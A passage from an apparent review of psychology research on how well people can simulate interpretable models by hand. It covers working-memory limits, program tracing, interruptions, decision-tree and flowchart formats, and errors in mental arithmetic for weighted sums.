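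A short problem can be harder than one with many steps. Halford and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Each step is easy. The day before yesterday was Sunday, five days before Friday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Halford and colleagues argue that planning these steps is the hard part, because the person has to relate several parts of the statement before dividing it up. Someone who simulates a tree or a network doesn't have to plan the steps, since the written-out model already gives them.

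To measure the limit itself, researchers need problems that people can't divide into steps. Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain used statistical interactions in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on the others. For example, icing might make people like chocolate cake more but carrot cake less, and this difference might depend on whether the cake is fresh. Thirty academics who were used to reading such data looked at bar graphs of interactions between two to five made-up variables and completed sentences that described them. The researchers timed the participants and asked how confident they were in each answer.

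Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, the academics did no better than chance. After the harder problems, they made comments such as "I kept losing information". Halford warned, in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), that a worker with too many variables to consider may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves some out. A person simulating a model could do the same and get a quick answer that might be wrong.

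The two figures of four differ slightly because the restaurant example includes the outcome as one of its variables, whereas a four-way interaction has four variables besides the outcome. The exact number may therefore depend on how one counts, but either way it applies to what a person must consider in one step. The experiment doesn't show that people fail at procedures with more than four inputs when they can take the inputs a few at a time.

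People take longer on problems that are more complex or have more steps. In the reasoning task in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, people took an average of 4.39 seconds on problems whose relations had two terms, 7.19 seconds with three terms and 9.75 seconds with four. They took 5.85 seconds on problems with one step and 8.37 seconds on problems with two. A second step added about as much time as another term in the relation, although in the theory they are different kinds of difficulty.

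### Tracing a program by hand

Tracing a program means following its instructions to work out its output for a given input. This is very close to what Lipton's definition requires of someone simulating a model. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) reports four small online experiments with people who could already read Python.

The first experiment measured memory without any calculation. Fifteen people saw ten name-value pairs such as x = 4, each for two seconds, and then had to give the value for every name in random order. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the names were letters and 7.2 when the names were nouns such as "cave", a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores varied a great deal, and five of the 15 people averaged nine or more in both conditions.

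These averages are well above Cowan's three to five. Crichton and colleagues had expected about five and attribute the higher figures to the lack of a distracting task before recall. The participants also worked unsupervised, so the researchers had to trust them not to write anything down.

In the second experiment, people had to calculate while reading an 11-line program one line at a time, without looking back. After the opening lines, each line defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones, and a trial ended at the first wrong answer. The 14 people in the analysis reached line 7.9 on average. Crichton and colleagues convert this to a capacity of 5.9 pairs and conclude that simple arithmetic doesn't reduce capacity, because 5.9 is not significantly lower than 6.5. That conclusion is weak because the two experiments tested memory in different ways and had too few people to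 detect a moderate reduction.

Of the 101 wrong answers, 53 could have come from swapping one variable for another. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, and a person has to calculate x − b, an answer of 1 suggests that they used t instead of b. Crichton and colleagues counted the other 48 as calculation errors. The median calculation error came at line 3.5 and the median swap at line 7, as one would expect if swaps become more common when people have more values to remember. The scoring method may exaggerate this pattern, because a random wrong answer is more likely to match a possible swap when there are more variables. Still, the swaps fit Oberauer's finding that people confuse items within a list much more often than they bring in new ones.

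The third experiment let people read the program in any order. Take these four lines, with u as the answer:

- r = 6
- s = 2
- t = r − s
- u = t + 5

A person tracing line by line works out r, s, t and u in turn, remembering each value until a later line uses it. A person tracing on demand starts at u, sees that it depends on t, and then sees that t depends on r and s. They have fewer values to remember but must also keep track of unfinished calculations, such as adding 5 to t.

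Crichton and colleagues blurred every line except the one under the cursor to record where each of 12 people looked. People traced on demand in 55% of trials and line by line in 45%, and nine of the 12 used the same strategy at least 70% of the time. The researchers treated going back to a line as a sign of forgetting. People returned to each line an average of 1.37 more times when they traced on demand, mostly to lines with calculations. Crichton and colleagues conclude that it is harder to keep track of unfinished calculations than to remember values. But some of these returns may be part of the strategy rather than lapses of memory, since a person who leaves a line to look up a value may need to go back to that line afterwards.

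In the fourth experiment, each calculation was in a separate function and people could see only one function at a time. The two strategies led to similar numbers of returns in this layout, so any advantage of working line by line depends on how the steps are laid out.

None of the programs contained an if-statement, the closest thing in code to a question in a decision tree. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about intermediate results (values a person works out in one step and needs in a later one) than about choosing between branches.

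### Losing one's place

When people saw one line at a time, the software decided which line came next. A person with a printed procedure has to keep track of their place themselves. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, measured how often people lose their place in a sequence of seven steps. Each letter of the word UNRAVEL stood for one step, and at each step the person made a choice about a letter and a digit on a screen. At U they said whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R whether it was red or yellow. After L they started again at U. The screen didn't show which step came next.

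About every six steps, the 300 students had to stop and type a few characters. These interruptions greatly increased the share of steps done out of order, but only on the step immediately afterwards:

| Average interruption | Sequence errors on the next step | Sequence errors on later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds (four characters) | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds (two characters) | 4.3% | 2.0% |

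The students made no more mistakes within a step after an interruption than at other times. Correct answers took about 0.3 seconds longer after the longer interruptions but were no slower after the shorter ones. Most of the effect of the interruptions did not show up in the timing.

Judging whether a letter is near the start of the alphabet took the students longer than judging a colour, but they were about equally likely to do either step out of order. Making the steps easier may therefore not help people keep their place. When people did the wrong step, it was usually close to the right one. After an interruption, they tended to repeat the step they had just done, while at other times they more often skipped one.

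Even low error rates add up over a long procedure. If a person has a 1.8% chance of losing their place at each step, and the steps are independent, their chance of losing it at least once is about 5% over three steps and 30% over twenty. The rates will depend on the task, and a written procedure may give more clues about the next step than the UNRAVEL screen did.

People also forget a final step more easily once they have achieved the main goal. Common examples are leaving the original in a photocopier or the change in a vending machine. Byrne and Bovair studied this in 1997 with a computer game in which players had to switch off a tracking device after destroying an enemy ship. Some players also had to remember letters while they played. Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008) report in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* that players with high working-memory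 capacity and no letters to remember forgot the final step about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for players with low capacity who had to remember letters. In *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, a computer simulation based on rehearsal, decay and activation spreading between memories reproduces this joint effect of capacity and load. Those mechanisms could therefore explain the result, but the simulation doesn't show that people use them.

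Li and colleagues used a simulated doughnut machine that people had to clean after each order, and sometimes interrupted them for 75 seconds. The 31 students in the data forgot to clean the machine in 29.8% of cases when the interruption came just before that step, 8.9% when it came earlier and 8.6% when there was none. They also chose the wrong next stage of the order 22.6% of the time immediately after an interruption, and about 1% of the time otherwise.

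The photocopier comparison only partly applies to simulating a model. The model's output is the main goal, so a person is unlikely to forget to report it. A small step after a long calculation, such as adding the bias after computing all the products, may be easier to miss.

*The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that interrupting people while they gathered information did not make their choices worse overall. It attributes this to people remembering some of the earlier information and combining it with what they found afterwards. Part of the information may be enough for a good choice, but not for simulating a model, where a single skipped step can change the output.

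### What paper, screens and calculators take over

Crichton and colleagues asked people not to take notes, and say that many of their experiments would have gone very differently with pen and paper. People who write down each intermediate result don't have to hold it in working memory, but they still have to copy it correctly and find it again under the right name. They could use t instead of b by reading the wrong line.

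Paper can also help people keep their place if it shows which steps they have done. The students in the UNRAVEL experiments had a sheet beside them throughout with the rules for every step, but it didn't show which step they had just done. A worksheet with a box for each result does, because the first empty box marks the next step. Li and colleagues deliberately removed this kind of clue by having the doughnut machine erase each entry once the person had confirmed it. They also describe an experiment by Chung and Byrne in which people stopped forgetting the final step of the tracking game when a visual cue appeared just before it. A static cue that appeared earlier had no reliable effect.

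A calculator does the arithmetic, but the person still has to enter the right numbers in the right order. Typing can make people lose their place, since even the interruptions that required typing only two characters doubled the rate of sequence errors. Altmann and colleagues think part of this effect came from shifting attention to unrelated material, so entering numbers that belong to the task may be less disruptive.

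| Aid | What it takes over | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Printed instructions | Remembering the steps | Hold values and keep their place |
| Notes | Holding intermediate results | Copy values and match them to names |
| Worksheet with a box for each result | Holding results and marking the next step | Copy values from the right boxes |
| Calculator | Arithmetic | Enter the right numbers and return to the right step |

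A screen could display more of what people otherwise have to remember. Crichton and colleagues suggest that programming tools should show the variables encountered so far to someone tracing line by line, and show where the program uses each variable to someone tracing on demand.

### Values held at once and places to get lost

These experiments point to two quantities that a researcher could count in any written procedure. One is the number of values a person has to hold in memory at once. Crichton and colleagues suggest counting it with a technique from compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer. For each variable, the technique finds the stretch from the line that defines it to the last line that uses it. At any given line, a person has to hold the values whose stretches overlap there. In the four-line program, a person has to hold r and s until they have worked out t, and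 then only t, so the maximum is two. Some functions in Python's standard library have 18 overlapping variables.

The other quantity is the number of steps at which a person can lose their place. It can be large even when there is little to remember. Someone counting peas holds only the total so far, but with 300 peas they have 299 chances to skip one or count one twice. Writing down the total after each pea would keep them from forgetting it, but they could still lose track of which peas they had counted unless they moved each one to another bowl.

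## How people follow branching instructions

A person stepping through a decision tree has very little to remember. Once a nurse has seen that a patient's heart rate is above 110, they can forget the number and move on to the question about temperature. Most of the effort goes into reading each question, checking the record and finding the next question. The time this takes depends on the tree's layout as well as its size.

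Wright and Reid (1973), in *Written Information*, gave people a set of complicated rules written as official-sounding prose, short sentences, a table or a branching diagram. People were slower and made more errors with the prose. The best of the other formats depended on how hard the problem was and whether people could see the rules or had to remember them. Kammann (1975), in *The Comprehensibility of Printed Instructions and the Flowchart Alternative*, also found that people understood telephone dialling instructions better from flowcharts than from ordinary printed text.

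### Why a diagram cuts search

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) explains how a diagram can be easier to use than a text with the same content. It calls two versions informationally equivalent if a person could work out everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent only if each inference is also about as quick and easy in both.

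Text presents items in a single sequence, so a reader has to search through it for a particular item, and the items for one step may be far apart. A diagram organises items by location, so a reader can often find everything for one step in one place, with the cue to the next step beside it. In a drawing of a decision tree, a line leads from each answer to the next question.

If a tree of 15 questions, with four on every route, is written as 15 unnumbered rules in random order, the reader has to search for the next rule after each answer and will read about eight rules to find it. A route of four questions takes three searches, or about 24 rules read, while on a diagram of the same tree the reader follows three lines.

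Numbering the questions removes much of this search, because an instruction such as "go to question 3" serves as an index. Larkin and Simon's point about text applies to lists without one. A drawing of the three-question hospital tree should therefore save little time over the numbered list, which is only a few lines long.

Larkin and Simon expected the format to have less effect on inference than on search. With either format, a nurse still has to decide whether 120 is more than 110. Larkin and Simon's evidence is a step-by-step analysis of physics and geometry problems, and they did not time people solving them. They also warned that a diagram helps only readers who know how to use it, which would explain why physics students often don't see the point of drawing one.

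### Forward and backward questions

In *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues define a forward question about a set of rules as asking which action follows from given conditions, and a backward question as asking which conditions lead to a given action. Simulating a model means answering a forward question, such as "Should the nurse call a doctor for this patient?" "Which patients need a doctor?" is a backward question, and the answer for the hospital tree is patients with a heart rate above 110 who also either have a temperature above 38.5 °C or are over 75.

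The distinction came out of experiments on how to write conditions in programming languages. Vessey and Weber (1982), in *Conditional Statements and Program Coding*, describe how Sime, Green and Guest had beginners write programs that cooked food for a "mechanical hare". In one language, a condition made the computer jump to a label elsewhere in the program, as in "if hard, go to L1". In the other, the consequences of each condition were nested beneath it. In the 1973 experiment, people using jumps took longer and made more logical errors. After a further experiment, Sime, Green and Guest suggested that programmers perform two different tasks, tracing the order of the steps and identifying the conditions under which each action happens.

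Green, in *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers* (1977), tested the two separately. Professional programmers read short programs in one of three notations:

- **Jumps:** a condition sends the reader to a label.
- **Nesting with "else":** "If the heart rate is above 110, … else no call."
- **Nesting with repeated conditions:** "If the heart rate is above 110, … not above 110: no call."

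When Green gave the programmers the conditions and asked for the action, they were only slightly faster with nesting than with jumps, and the two kinds of nesting did not differ significantly. When he gave them the action and asked for the conditions, they were 15% faster with repeated conditions than with jumps, and 7% faster than with "else".

Repeating the condition after an "else" helps people answer backward questions because they start at the action and work back. If they reach an "else" alone, they have to look for the condition it belongs to. People going forward have just read the condition and don't need the reminder.

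Vessey and Weber object that Sime, Green and Guest indented the nested programs but not the jumps. In their own experiment, they allowed indentation in the jump language, gave beginners a finished design and taught them how to turn it into code. They found no clear advantage for nesting, although people took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long to write indented jumps as indented nested programs. This result doesn't contradict Green's, because the task was writing. Vessey and Weber suspected that nesting would be better for tracing.

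### The same rule in two forms

A rule from an experiment on cooking instructions shows how much the direction can matter. As a tree, it reads:

- Is it leafy? If yes, is it green? If yes, grill it. If it isn't green, is it hairy? If yes, roast it. If no, boil it.
- If it isn't leafy, is it cold? If yes, boil it. If no, fry it.

Sorted by outcome, the same rule reads:

- Grill it if it is leafy and green.
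- Fry it if it is not leafy and not cold.
- Boil it if it is not leafy and cold, or if it is leafy, not green and not hairy.
- Roast it if it is leafy, not green and hairy.

A person using the tree answers three questions to reach "boil" for something leafy that is neither green nor hairy. A person working down the outcome list makes seven checks, if they drop each line as soon as a condition fails. To answer the backward question "when do I roast?", a person reads one line of the outcome list. With the tree, they must find "roast" and work back up through three questions, keeping track of the answer at each. "Boil" is harder because it appears in two places in the tree, and a person who finds one may not look for the other.

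*Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames, 1997) describes how Green, Petre and Bellamy tested rules like these in 1991. They used both text forms and two kinds of diagram from LabVIEW, a programming language in which users connect boxes with wires. Five people with at least six months' experience of LabVIEW answered 16 questions each. As expected, the better form depended on the direction of the question, but Blackwell and colleagues note that the effect was smaller than predicted.

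Participants could answer a forward question with one click, but a backward question took six clicks, or twelve if the outcome had two routes. Green, Petre and Bellamy therefore analysed the two directions separately. Any test that times simulation has a similar problem, because the recorded time includes entering the answer. A model that outputs a yes or no would have an unfair advantage over one whose output people have to type as a decimal.

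### Flowcharts against text

Some experiments show a large advantage for diagrams. In *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode*, Scanlan (1989) compared flowcharts with pseudocode, a mixture of ordinary language and programming notation. Programming students studied three sets of conditional rules of varying complexity and answered questions about them. They understood the flowcharts faster and more accurately, and the difference was large even for the simplest rules. Scanlan also graphed how long students looked at each version while answering. The graph, reproduced on the blog Modeling Languages, shows that the flowcharts' advantage grew with complexity. We would expect this if diagrams help mainly by reducing the need to search.

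According to Blackwell and colleagues, Scanlan asked the students backward questions, about the conditions needed to trigger an action. The flowcharts therefore helped the students even when they had to work against the arrows. Because the questions were backward, the students' times are not simulation times, though a format that reduces search in one direction may well reduce it in the other.

Ranger (1990), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode'*, objected that Scanlan had tested only a restricted part of real programming, because none of the three test algorithms contained a loop. The restriction is an advantage for studying decision trees, which have no loops either.

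In other experiments, people did better with text than with diagrams. In the LabVIEW experiment, they took about twice as long with diagrams as with text. Kiper and colleagues repeated it with nine programmers who had over three years' experience but had hardly used LabVIEW, and text again gave better results.

The LabVIEW diagrams are different from flowcharts. One LabVIEW format looks like an electronic circuit, with wires running from every condition through symbols for "and", "or" and "not" to the outcomes. The reader has to combine several wires to get an answer. In the other format, the reader clicks switches to reveal one case at a time. A flowchart has one question at each point and one line for each answer, so it is much closer to a drawing of a decision tree. Participants in Kiper and colleagues' first experiment complained that the wires were hard to follow, particularly where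 they crossed. The researchers then made the wires light up when someone clicked on a condition or an outcome, and their results supported the prediction that this would help.

Practice also matters. Programmers spend years reading nested text, and Kiper and colleagues suspected that this explained some of its advantage. They tested engineers, technical managers and others who worked with technology but did not regularly program, and found support for the idea that diagrams suit such people better than programmers. Blackwell and colleagues describe a related difference between electronics experts, who used the way components were grouped on the page, and LabVIEW programmers, who seemed unaware of such groupings and sometimes changed strategy mid-task. The fastest format for a programmer may therefore not be the fastest for a doctor.

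### Flowcharts as an extra document

Kiper and colleagues also mention five experiments from 1977 in which people wrote, understood, corrected and modified programs. Shneiderman and others found no significant difference between those who used detailed flowcharts and those who did not. A flowchart can help with only part of such work. In *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation*, Shneiderman later tested people's understanding of a 223-line program that managed five lists of items. Descriptions of how the program stored its data helped them more than descriptions of the order of its steps, whether in text or graphics. With a decision tree, however, the order of the questions is nearly all a person needs to know to simulate it.

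Curtis and colleagues separated the wording of program documentation from its layout in 1989. They tested professional programmers with nine formats, combining three kinds of wording or symbols with three layouts. Ordinary prose was the worst wording for most tasks. Layout had only small effects, mostly because a branching layout helped when the order of steps was important. Chattratichart and Kuljis, in *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture* (2001), estimated the average times from graphs of the results for the versions with symbols:

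| Layout | Forward question | Backward question |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 38 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Branching | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Hierarchical | 39 seconds | 36 seconds |

The branching layout saved about 2 seconds, or 5%, on forward questions. That is much less than Scanlan's results might suggest, and in an experiment with few participants, differences between people could easily hide an effect this small.

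### Keeping the whole tree in view

Chattratichart and Kuljis ran two experiments with first-year students. In the first, 21 students used short diagrams that rarely required scrolling, and took about as long on backward questions as on forward ones. With a text version of a program that had the same kind of branching, they were significantly slower on backward questions. In the second, 60 students used longer diagrams that required scrolling. These students were slower on backward questions with all five layouts.

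Chattratichart and Kuljis suggest that people can use a diagram's layout to search in either direction as long as they can see the whole diagram. Once they have to scroll, they lose this help, and the direction in which the program runs matters more. This is plausible, but the longer diagrams also contained different programs, so the experiments can't separate the effect of scrolling from the effect of length.

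Drawn trees take up a lot of space. A full tree with a path length of three has eight end points, and one with a path length of six has 64. *Flowcharts versus program design languages*, a 1983 experiment on writing program designs, suggests that people abbreviate when space runs short. Designers who drew flowcharts used considerably more abbreviations than those who wrote structured text, which may have made the flowcharts harder to read. The flowchart designs were also less detailed and of lower quality.

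### Trees against tables

A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the action for each. To answer a forward question, a person finds the row or column that matches the case. They don't have to follow a route, but they may have to check several conditions that a tree would let them skip.

Vessey and Weber compared trees, tables and structured English in *Structured tools and conditional logic* (1986). People working out which conditions called for which action did best with trees and worst with tables. When they turned the rules into a sequence of program code, they did equally well with trees and structured English, and again worst with tables. Someone writing code from a table has to choose an order, which a tree already has.

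*Decision trees versus decision tables for audit test data design* (1986) reports some support for the opposite ranking, with tables ahead of trees. The task was to design data for checking whether a program works. Good test data covers every relevant combination of conditions, and a table sets these combinations out side by side, so the task may favour tables. The authors considered the results problematic and called for a replication.

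The two experiments show that the ranking of formats can reverse when the task changes, so we can't tell from a result on designing or writing rules which format is faster to simulate. Neither experiment measured how long people take to look up one case. Researchers have since tested machine-learned trees and tables more directly on people.

### What slows down a single question

Path length counts every question as one, but some questions take much longer than others. In *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson measured how quickly and accurately 222 professional programmers could interpret short pieces of code that did similar things in different ways. Some negations made a condition harder to understand but others did not, so adding a fixed amount for each "not" is not enough to correct a path length. The programmers also found loops significantly harder than if-statements,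 and an operation count that treats the two alike would miss this difference.

Negation is especially awkward when the answer is also negative. If the hospital asked "Is the temperature not above 38.5 °C?", a nurse with a feverish patient would have to say "no" to mean that the temperature was high. "Is the temperature above 38.5 °C?" divides the patients in the same way and avoids the problem.

A question can also contain several conditions. The cooking rule for "boil" is a single line but has five conditions joined by "and" and "or". If a tree used this rule as one question, the path length would be one, but a person would still have to check up to five conditions and know which ones belonged together.

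Moyer and Landauer found in *Time Required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality* (1967) that people take longer to choose the larger of two digits when the digits are close together. A person may therefore take slightly longer to compare a heart rate of 112 with a threshold of 110 than to compare a heart rate of 160 with it, although both patients follow the same path. Decimals can also cause errors, since a person who reads the digits after the point as a whole number could think that 38.45 is more than 38.5. Trees fitted by a computer often have thresholds such as 38.472. Rounding them would make the comparisons easier but could change the output for a few inputs.

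Unfamiliar terms can also slow people down. Someone without medical training may not know what "ST segment" means or where to find it on a record, and looking it up could take longer than following the rest of the tree. The same delay occurs with a network that uses that input, although a person following the tree may take a branch that skips it.

### Rules that people have learned

Response times suggest that people sometimes apply learned rules as a series of tests. Bradmetz and Mathy (2008), in *Response Times Seen as Decompression Times in Boolean Concept Use*, taught undergraduates to classify objects that differed in two or three yes-or-no features, then timed their responses to each object. A model in which people checked the features one at a time in a fixed order fitted the times better than one in which they compared each object with remembered examples.

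If the one-at-a-time model is right, a nurse who knows the hospital tree by heart should take longer over a patient who needs all three questions than over one who needs only the first. If the nurse had learned an equivalent rule that started with age, different patients could take longer.

People can learn the same categories through different tests, so averaging their response times can hide each person's pattern. Lafond, Lacouture and Cohen (2009), in *Decision-Tree Models of Categorization Response Times, Choice Proportions, and Typicality Judgments*, fitted decision-tree models to each participant separately. The models had to account for response times, the categories people chose, and how typical of a category they judged each object to be. A good fit makes it plausible that a person used a series of tests but doesn't prove it, since other processes might produce similar times.

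This work supports the assumption behind path length, that more tests take more time, but the measured times don't apply to a printed tree. In a classification experiment, people learn the rule from examples and feedback, then apply it from memory, often to objects whose features they can see at a glance. Someone simulating a printed tree doesn't have to discover or remember the rule, but has to read each question, find the value in a record and locate the next question, so a time per test taken from the classification work would probably be much too short.

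The difference can also shrink with practice. A nurse who uses the same tree every day will soon stop reading it, and may recognise a common kind of patient without going through the questions. The response time then measures how well the nurse has learned the tree. To measure simulation, a researcher would need to use unfamiliar trees or check whether the times fall over the session.

### Short trees in medicine

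Doctors have used trees about as small as the hospital example. The physicians Lee Green and David Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, studied a hospital that was sending too many patients with suspected heart trouble to intensive care. They proposed a tree with three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat's trace? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
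2. If no, is chest pain the main complaint? If no, send the patient to an ordinary bed.
3. If yes, does the patient have any one of several other risk factors, such as a previous heart attack? If yes, the patient goes to the coronary care unit, and otherwise to an ordinary bed.

Psychologists call this a fast-and-frugal tree, one in which at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision. Such a tree with three questions has four end points, whereas a full tree with three questions on every route has eight. The tree for calling a doctor is also fast and frugal.

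Path length can understate the work because the third question can require several checks. If the list has five risk factors, a patient with chest pain but none of the factors needs seven checks, although the path length is three. A patient with an ST change needs only one check. Doctors can probably make each check quickly because they know the terms, but a layperson might take far longer on the same tree.

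Green and Mehr reported how well the tree sorted patients, but not how quickly doctors could work through it. The alternative was a prediction instrument based on logistic regression, which required doctors to consult a chart of probabilities and use a pocket calculator. The tree sorted patients at least as well, and it replaced a weighted sum with questions that doctors could answer without arithmetic.

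## How people compute and judge weighted sums

Weighted sums, the kind of calculation that Green and Mehr's tree replaced, make up nearly all the work of simulating a network. On Slack and colleagues' worksheet, the total for unit g is (−85 × −0.21) + (−17 × 0.05) − 0.58. A person without a calculator might work it out like this:

1. Multiply 85 by 21 to get 1,785.
2. Put the decimal point back to get 17.85. The two minus signs cancel, so the product is positive.
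3. Keep 17.85 in mind and multiply 17 by 5 to get 85.
4. Put the decimal point back to get 0.85. Only one of the numbers is negative, so the product is −0.85.
5. Add −0.85 to 17.85 to get 17.
6. Subtract 0.58 to get 16.42.

Most people would break the first step into smaller ones, multiplying 85 by 20, remembering 1,700 and then adding another 85. For each term, the person has to multiply, place the decimal point and get the sign right while remembering the running total, whereas a question in a decision tree needs only a comparison.

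### Keeping a running total

Graham Hitch showed in 1978 that people quickly forget intermediate results they don't use at once. He read multi-digit addition problems aloud, and people solved them in stages. They made more errors in a part of the answer when they had to delay writing it down. For unit g, a person should therefore do better by adding each product to the total straight away than by saving all the products until the end.

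Even a single running total is hard to keep. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, Neth and Payne (2025) showed 21 students lists of four to six single digits. The students pressed a key to see each digit in turn and typed the total at the end. They got between 5% and 23% of the lists wrong, depending on how often the running total landed on a round number. With lists of 8 to 12 digits, shown two at a time, they got 20% to 29% wrong. If mistakes are equally likely at every addition, the error rate is roughly 3% or 4% per addition. However, the students were under time pressure and had only two seconds to enter each total.

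The time per addition also varied:

| Addition | Example | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a round number | 10 + 5 | 0.64 seconds |
| Reaching a round number | 15 + 5 | 0.82 seconds |
| Staying below the next round number | 15 + 4 | 0.94 seconds |
| Passing a round number | 15 + 6 | 1.30 seconds |

An operation count treats all four types of addition as one step, although the slowest took twice as long as the fastest. Larger numbers also took longer to add, but size explained much less of the variation in time than the type of addition did.

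People add better when they can see the numbers. In *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory* (Furst and Hitch, 2000), students added pairs of three-digit numbers, sometimes while repeating the word "the" to stop them from silently rehearsing digits. When the numbers disappeared after four seconds, repeating the word raised the error rate from 16% to 32%. When the numbers stayed on the screen, the error rate was about 10% either way. Furst and Hitch conclude that people use the phonological loop to store the problem. Students made significantly fewer errors overall when the numbers stayed visible, but the difference between the two displays in the effect of repeating the word fell short of statistical significance. Adams and Hitch (1997), in *Working memory and children's mental addition*, found that children aged 7 to 11 could add larger numbers when the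 numbers stayed in view.

Someone with a worksheet can see the inputs and weights throughout, so they mainly have to remember the numbers they produce themselves. Writing these down saves time as well as memory. *Working Memory and Multi-Digit Arithmetic* (Cross, 2004) describes experiments by Heathcote in which people added three-digit numbers faster when they recorded partial totals. They were slower and made more errors when the numbers were side by side instead of in a column. So a formula written on one line, like the one for unit g, is probably not the best layout for a person.

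### Carrying

Students in Furst and Hitch's second experiment added numbers that stayed visible while they alternated aloud between letters and days of the week ("D, Friday, E, Saturday"). They got about 1% of the problems wrong when there was nothing to carry, 30% with one carry and 45% with two. Their error rate on the letters and days also rose, from 10.5% with no carries to 24.7% with two. In a third experiment, students who did only the letters and days were about as accurate over 60 seconds as over 15, which ruled out the possibility that these extra errors occurred just because problems with carries take longer.

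Forgotten carries made up 51% of the wrong digits in the second experiment and 57% in the third, while unnecessary carries made up only about 10%. Furst and Hitch think carrying is hard because people have to stop themselves from moving straight to the next column as usual. They also consider another explanation, that a carry is a kind of mental marker and people can keep track of only a few markers at once, so carrying would compete with remembering one's place in a long procedure. The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, but writing the carried digit above the next column should help with either problem.

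### How much a memory load slows arithmetic

*The role of working memory in mental arithmetic* (DeStefano and LeFevre, 2004) reviewed research on problems ranging from 3 + 4 to 345 + 29. It concluded that the phonological loop, the store for images and the central executive all contribute under different conditions, and that even single-digit problems need the central executive.

Chen and Bailey (2021), in *Dual-Task Studies of Working Memory and Arithmetic Performance*, later combined 21 studies with 1,049 participants. People solved arithmetic problems 7% to 19% more slowly while also doing a memory task, and tasks that loaded the central executive slowed them most. Chen (2022), in *The role of dual-task experiments in working memory and arithmetic performance*, adds that the delay was roughly proportional to the time the arithmetic took on its own. Holding a running total might therefore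 slow a person by a fraction of a second on 3 × 4 but by several seconds on 85 × 21.

This slowdown is modest, and it may be an overestimate because small studies with weak effects appear to have gone unpublished. But the meta-analysis did not cover errors. Furst and Hitch's students gave far more wrong answers under load. Cross found that times and errors followed different patterns in his experiments, and he recommends errors as the main measure. A test of simulation time would need to measure errors too, because a person who forgets a carry may finish sooner than one who remembers it.

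An earlier experiment suggested that multiplication depends on verbal working memory and subtraction on visual working memory. Chen tested this again with 100 people and found no such difference, a result also reported in *No Clear Support for Differential Influences of Visuospatial and Phonological Resources* by Chen, Bailey and Jaeggi. Showing people the numbers as pictures, or reading them aloud, is therefore unlikely to remove the working memory load for one particular operation.

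### Products, signs and decimal points

People know small products by heart but have to calculate larger ones. Cross describes two experiments by Seitz and Schumann-Hengsteler on mental multiplication. Participants made too few errors on problems such as 3 × 4 for the researchers to analyse. Preventing them from rehearsing silently slowed them down on problems such as 8 × 17 but not on the easy ones. Multiplying by a weight of 3 or by a weight of 2.42 counts as one operation, but only the weight of 3 is likely to give a product that people can remember.

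People computing a weighted sum also have to switch between multiplying and adding, and they sometimes do the wrong one. Cross cites work by Campbell in which people gave answers such as 18 for 2 + 9 and 12 for 4 × 8. They made this error more often on additions than on multiplications.

None of the experiments described so far used decimals or negative numbers, so they probably underestimate how often people would make mistakes on an ordinary network unit. The effect of a mistake also depends on where it happens. If a person working on unit g forgets that the product of two negative numbers is positive, the first term becomes −17.85 and the total −19.28. The activation function then gives zero instead of 16.42, so the unit adds nothing to the rest of the calculation. A forgotten carry in the last decimal place would change the total by only 0.1.

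For unit h, a person hardly needs to calculate. Its total is (−85 × 1.32) + (−17 × 0.06) + 0.31. Both products are negative, and the first is obviously much larger in magnitude than 0.31, so the output must be zero. The person gets the exact output from the signs and a rough idea of size, but hasn't stepped through every calculation, which Lipton's definition requires.

### Judging a total without calculating it

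People often combine pieces of information, which psychologists call cues, without explicit arithmetic, for example when they judge how ill a patient is from several symptoms. *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making* (Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson, 2008) discusses a theory of such judgements called Sigma, for "summation". In this theory, people consider the cues one at a time and move an estimate up or down for each. If the cues don't combine by adding, people rely on memories of similar cases instead.

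Suppose someone learns to judge how poisonous an insect is from its legs and its colour. If long legs always add 4 points and red always adds 3, they can learn the two effects separately. If red matters only on insects with long legs, no fixed number of points for red will work, and it may be easier to remember individual insects. Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson tested this difference in three experiments in 2008. People seemed to add the cues' effects when the correct answer was their sum, and to rely more on remembered examples when it was not.

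People also add when they should multiply. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) asked people to combine several probabilities and found that they used additive shortcuts in all but the simplest cases. The shortcuts were surprisingly accurate, but people were consistently right only when the problems were framed in an additive way. Adding can work when the probabilities are small. If two independent risks are 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one happening is 28%, close to the sum of 30%. With risks of 60% and 70%, the chance is 88%, but the sum is an impossible 130%.

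*Information integration in multiple-cue judgments* (Slovic and Brehmer, 1980) tested whether people simplify a judgement with several cues by treating curved relationships as straight ones. Three experiments did not support this idea. A person who prefers adding may therefore cope with one input whose effect levels off, but still have trouble when the effect of one input depends on another.

### Guessing a unit's output

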